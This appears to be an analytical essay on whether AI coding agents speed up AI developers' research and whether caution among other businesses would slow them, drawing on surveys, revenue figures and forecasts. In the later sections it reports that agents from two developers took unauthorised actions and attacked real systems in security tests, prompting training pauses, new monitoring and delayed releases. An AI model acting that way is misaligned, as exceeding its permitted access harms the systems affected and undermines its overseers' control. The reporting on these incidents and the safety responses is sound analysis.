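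Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, well under METR's 80%, after accounting for extra chips. If agents made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips as well, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. In the formula above, tripling both labour and research compute triples progress, and nearly half of the gain comes from the chips.

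*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for research and development, so both could be right. OpenAI's data also don't separate the effect of Codex from the effect of compute. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as Codex use grew, but researchers also had much more computing power by then.

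If Tadepalli is right, customer spending may speed up research more by paying for chips than by improving coding agents. That would support the funding version of premise 3 and make premise 4 less important, because revenue from any product can pay for chips.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

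In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and described exceeding that as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the twofold threshold.

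Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The statement shows that the company with the most complete data expects AI to double progress, and was willing to say so in a legal document. It doesn't confirm METR's estimate that AI has already doubled progress, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

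### Whether customers and researchers use the same agents

The coding agents that AI developers sell appear to overlap a great deal with those their own researchers use, though most of the evidence is indirect. If the two were separate, sales could still pay for research, but improvements to the product wouldn't help it. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the systems that speed up their work as coding agents. OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. Anthropic used Claude Code internally before releasing it as a product.

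Customers' coding agents tend to lag behind the ones AI researchers use, because AI developers use new models internally before they sell them and may never sell some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady rate of progress apart from one jump, with the Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include internal models.

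Researchers also use far more computing power than typical customers. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing power a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. Businesses spend an average of $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code. An Uber engineer spending $600 a day would reach the company's June limit of $1,500 a month in two and a half days. Even with the same model and harness, a typical customer buys a small fraction of the agent work that a frontier researcher gets.

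Developers don't publish how much of their models' training consists of commercial coding tasks or research tasks, so outsiders can't measure how much of the training is shared. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models may be getting better at choosing experiments as a by-product of general improvement. In that case, training an agent to repair payment systems may also make it a somewhat better researcher. But the agents in these tests struggled most with telling luck from a real effect and with deciding when to abandon an approach. Developers can't learn much about either skill from customers who want a bug fixed and already have a test for it.

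## Whether caution in other sectors slows developers

The argument concludes, in premise 5, that AI developers will carry on at the same pace even if firms keep agents away from loans, diagnoses and insurance claims. This is too strong, because caution outside software costs developers money that could have paid for research. It is more plausible that such caution slows them only a little, but that depends on how much money they would lose and what they would cut first.

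### How firms use agents outside software

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Most of these agents had little freedom. Of the 60 practitioners who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they checked results, 74% relied on people.

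In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for a treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Its builders learn about mistakes only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent maintained computer infrastructure inside a sandbox, where automated tests checked its work. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which an agent gets quick feedback.

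These figures include some software agents, so they don't measure other sectors alone. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, and much better models were arriving as the study ended. The contrast with coding is also smaller than it looks, because a typical prompt in Anthropic's study of Claude Code set off around ten actions. People can therefore step in about as often in an ordinary coding session as they can with an ordinary business agent. The long runs that set coding apart come from a small group of heavy users.

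Newer surveys are larger but less detailed. The consultancy McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling chatbots, which leave each step to a person, was far more common. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 47% of respondents' organisations were doing so.

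McKinsey also asked where in the organisation agents had reached this stage, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports the answers:

| Function | Respondents scaling agents |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

By this count, firms are about as slow to adopt agents widely in software engineering as in knowledge management, so software departments don't appear much bolder than others. In response to a separate question about tools, about two in ten firms said they were scaling coding agents, perhaps because departments other than engineering use them too. Coding stands out much more in spending than in the number of firms that have adopted agents widely.

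Two surveys from the autumn suggest that many companies now have agents but few rely on them. KPMG found that 62% of large firms were deploying agents (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*). Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, found that 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). The surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 62% and 79% isn't a trend.

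Blake also cites Gartner's forecast that firms will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, mainly because of unclear value and poor governance. Gartner first published this forecast in June 2025, before most of the growth in coding agents. Even if the forecast comes true, developers will lose little revenue from cancelled pilots, because pilots use few tokens. Some early adopters have narrowed their efforts without giving up. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan and the IT services firm Kyndryl were turning to fewer, better-targeted deployments.

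### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers could make firms more cautious by refusing to pay for damage that AI causes. Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered it by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a competitor. Insurers worry that one AI error could lead to thousands of claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system, which can pass an entire defective production run.

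The standard definition of generative AI covers systems that create text, images, audio, video "or code", so insurers have made no exception for software. If an agent writes the code for a medical device and the device hurts a patient, the manufacturer could be without cover. But the usual damage from a bad code change is an outage or a lost sale, which general liability policies often don't cover. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant to these losses because it applies to errors and omissions policies, which pay for financial losses caused by faulty professional work. It also applies to policies that protect directors.

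Nobody knows yet how many businesses have lost cover for AI risks. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, summarises an analysis of over 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the AI exclusions. About 40% of these exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when another policy reaches its limit. Filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it, and the association notes that insurers may hold it in reserve. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July a Verisk executive who had helped write the standard clauses still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

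Competition may limit the use of these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expects insurers to adopt some kind of exclusion rapidly, but she also expects some to cover AI for an extra premium. Customers would probably pay it. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds would accept premiums at least 10% higher, according to Risk & Insurance's *Businesses Want to Insure Against AI Risks as Adoption Soars* (2025). The analysts who studied the filings predict that some policies will cover AI use that a customer discloses and an auditor can check. Such policies would give firms a reason to log what their agents do, which banks already require of coding agents.

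### What halving other spending would cost

Menlo Ventures attributes $34.0 billion of the $77.3 billion market for AI applications to coding, which leaves $43.3 billion for everything else. If caution halved that remainder, firms would spend about $21.7 billion less, or 28% of the application market. Developers would notice a loss on that scale, so caution in other sectors can affect them through revenue alone.

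The developers' own share of the loss is harder to calculate, because other companies sell many of these applications and developers also sell direct access to their models. Menlo estimates that frontier developers receive about $122 billion, or 69%, of the $176.8 billion that businesses spend on using AI each year. Chatbots and assistants bring in $25.0 billion, of which $9.5 billion goes to other companies, leaving the developers about $15.5 billion. Half of that is about $7.8 billion.

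This is a low estimate, since cautious firms would also buy less model access. After subtracting revenue from chatbots and the $24.0 billion for Claude Code and Codex, about $82.5 billion of the developers' revenue remains. Suppose all of it is for model access, half of it is unrelated to coding, and caution halves that part too. Developers would then lose another $20.6 billion.

The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect on research. If research compute fell by the same percentage as revenue and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by the amounts in the last column.

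| What caution halves | Revenue lost per year | Share of developers' business revenue | Slowdown in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own chatbots | $7.8 billion | 6% | 3% |
| Chatbots and model access for work other than coding | $28.4 billion | 23% | 11% |

If progress is 11% slower for a year, developers end up about six weeks behind where they would have been. The delay could be longer, because AI labour also runs on chips and might shrink with the budget, but it is more likely to be shorter. Losing customers also removes some serving costs, and investors could cover much of the shortfall for a while, as Anthropic's cash reserves suggest.

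Halving is also a severe assumption, because firms that distrust agents usually supervise them more closely and keep paying. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, most of them presumably from frontier developers. Teams considered the running costs negligible compared with the cost of expert staff. Business spending on customer success, where mistakes reach the public, still grew 4.3-fold in a year.

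However, supervision can reduce a customer's bill even if the customer stays. In the earlier example, an agent that took 100 steps in one run cost as much as 595,000 new tokens. Ten runs of ten steps, each starting with an empty history, would cost as much as 145,000. A firm that breaks work into short, separate pieces so that people can check them may pay about a quarter as much for the same number of steps. If a person only approves each stage and the agent continues with its full history, the firm doesn't get this saving.

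### Whether research on coding would be protected

Premise 5 could still hold after a fall in revenue if developers protected the research that matters most for automating their own work. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its research compute on coding and then loses 23% of its total research compute. To keep coding research at its old size, it has to raise coding's share to 52% and cut all other research by 38%. This is possible, but the cut to other research would be painful.

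A developer would probably try to avoid cutting coding agents first, because they bring in revenue and also help its own researchers. OpenAI kept its coding work when it cut side projects in March 2026, although it was responding to competition rather than to cautious customers.

Caution in other sectors could even give coding research more chips in the short run. Anthropic's heavy use of expensive short-term contracts suggests that it can't get enough chips through ordinary channels. While chips are scarce, customers and researchers compete for them, so a hospital that cancels its AI assistant leaves more for research. If non-coding work used half of Anthropic's serving compute in the first half of 2026, and caution halved that work, the freed chips would add around 12% to research compute, provided Anthropic could move them to research.

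The argument that spending on coding agents protects developers from caution in other sectors weakens over several years, because some of their research serves every customer. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model from an enormous body of text. The same model then writes both code and letters, so a smaller pretraining budget hurts both. Investors also value developers for the work their agents might do across the whole economy. If hospitals, insurers and law firms showed that they would never let an agent act without approval, developers would find it harder to raise money for any research, including research on code.

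Caution in other sectors may send some money toward coding agents instead of away from developers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with agentic coding tools. An insurer that won't let an agent settle claims, for example, can still pay for a coding agent to write ordinary claims software, whose rules its staff can read and test before any customer is affected. Nobody has measured how much spending moves this way, and many of the 32% may have been trying to avoid a licence fee rather than AI risk.

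### From coding agents to office agents

The boundary between coding and other work is becoming less useful, because developers are selling the machinery of coding agents to people who don't write code. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, after customers had started using Claude Code for other chores. A user gives it access to a folder on a computer. It can then sort the files, turn a pile of receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from scattered notes, working through the steps much as Claude Code works through a bug. Legal software has moved in the same direction. Menlo reports that Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers, both rebuilt contract review around agents. (Menlo has invested in Legora.)

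This history supports the argument in one respect, because developers did not need approval from cautious sectors to build an agent that could work through a long office task. Demand from programmers and the developers' own needs had already produced the agent loop, the permissions and the habit of checking results, so a law firm that hesitates is delaying the sale of a product that mostly exists.

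But the same history gives office workers more influence over what developers do next. If one agent serves both markets, developers improve it partly so that they can sell it to accountants and lawyers. Caution among office buyers would then reduce the return on the research that premise 5 assumes is safe. Developers also have to spend part of their next investment on checks that a software company would never need, because a compiler can't test a contract or a budget. The rapid growth of customer service in Ramp's data suggests that the market outside coding is no longer small.

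### What slowed developers in 2026

Several things held developers back in 2026, none of them obviously caused by cautious customers. In the summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after their agents had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* attributes the order to undefined national security concerns. A chip shortage also raised costs throughout the year.

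The largest voluntary step was announced on 30 November in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, reached a higher standard. These are separate decisions, though some headlines reported them as a single six-week release delay. The pause on releases has no announced end date.

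The pause on releases is the better test of premise 5, because it means giving up sales. Anthropic's customers must use older models while its own staff can, in principle, keep using newer ones. A developer that can afford this does not depend on selling its latest model to fund its research, at least for some months. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but holding back a finished product does cost money. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

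Anthropic also restricted its own researchers, limiting internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

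Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the six-week delay in pretraining to matter very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small largely because Anthropic can keep running experiments and improving its existing models in the meantime.

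The 14-day wait does more in the same model because it keeps each new system away from the researchers it would speed up:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

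Lifland gives these as medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so it has no reason to exaggerate the effect of the company's measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic would risk its reputation if that came out. Outsiders can't settle the question, but if the first commenter is right, even an estimate of two or three days is too high.

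Compared with these estimates, the effect of customers' caution looks less negligible than premise 5 suggests. In the severe case above, caution cost developers 23% of their business revenue and put them about six weeks behind after a year. That calculation is far cruder than Lifland's and ignores investors, so the real delay could easily be only a few days. The comparison mainly shows that anything that slows research has to affect either the researchers' tools or their chips. A bank that keeps agents out of its lending decisions has no control over the tools and affects the chips only through its small share of developers' revenue.

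### Whether the incidents changed what businesses bought

The summer's incidents gave buyers an unusually good reason to reconsider. Agents from two of the largest suppliers had ignored limits and attacked real systems, and newspapers covered the incidents for weeks. If caution among customers could slow developers, some of that caution should have appeared in the autumn's figures.

Evidence that the incidents slowed spending on coding agents is hard to find. Menlo's estimate of very fast growth in coding spending dates from September, after the incidents. Spending by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data dipped in August, which fits the timing, but many firms were trying to control costs that summer, and the group's spending rose again in October. OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn, reportedly because its model was poorly received. McKinsey's survey closed in June, too early to show any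 effect. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked buyers directly whether the incidents changed their plans.

Buyers may have had reasons not to react to the incidents. They happened in the developers' own tests or in outside evaluations, and Anthropic's involved models running without their normal safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An engineer whose agent has fixed receipts for a year without trouble may give that experience more weight than the incidents. Large contracts also take months to change, so buyers could still react when they renew in 2027, perhaps by demanding better logs and narrower permissions before any cut in spending.

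The developers reacted faster than their customers. OpenAI introduced alerts that automatically pause a model if staff don't resolve a concern within 30 minutes. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. According to Nolan, both companies were trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival. A buyer who lost faith in OpenAI could move to Anthropic, which would hurt OpenAI but leave total spending on coding agents about the same.
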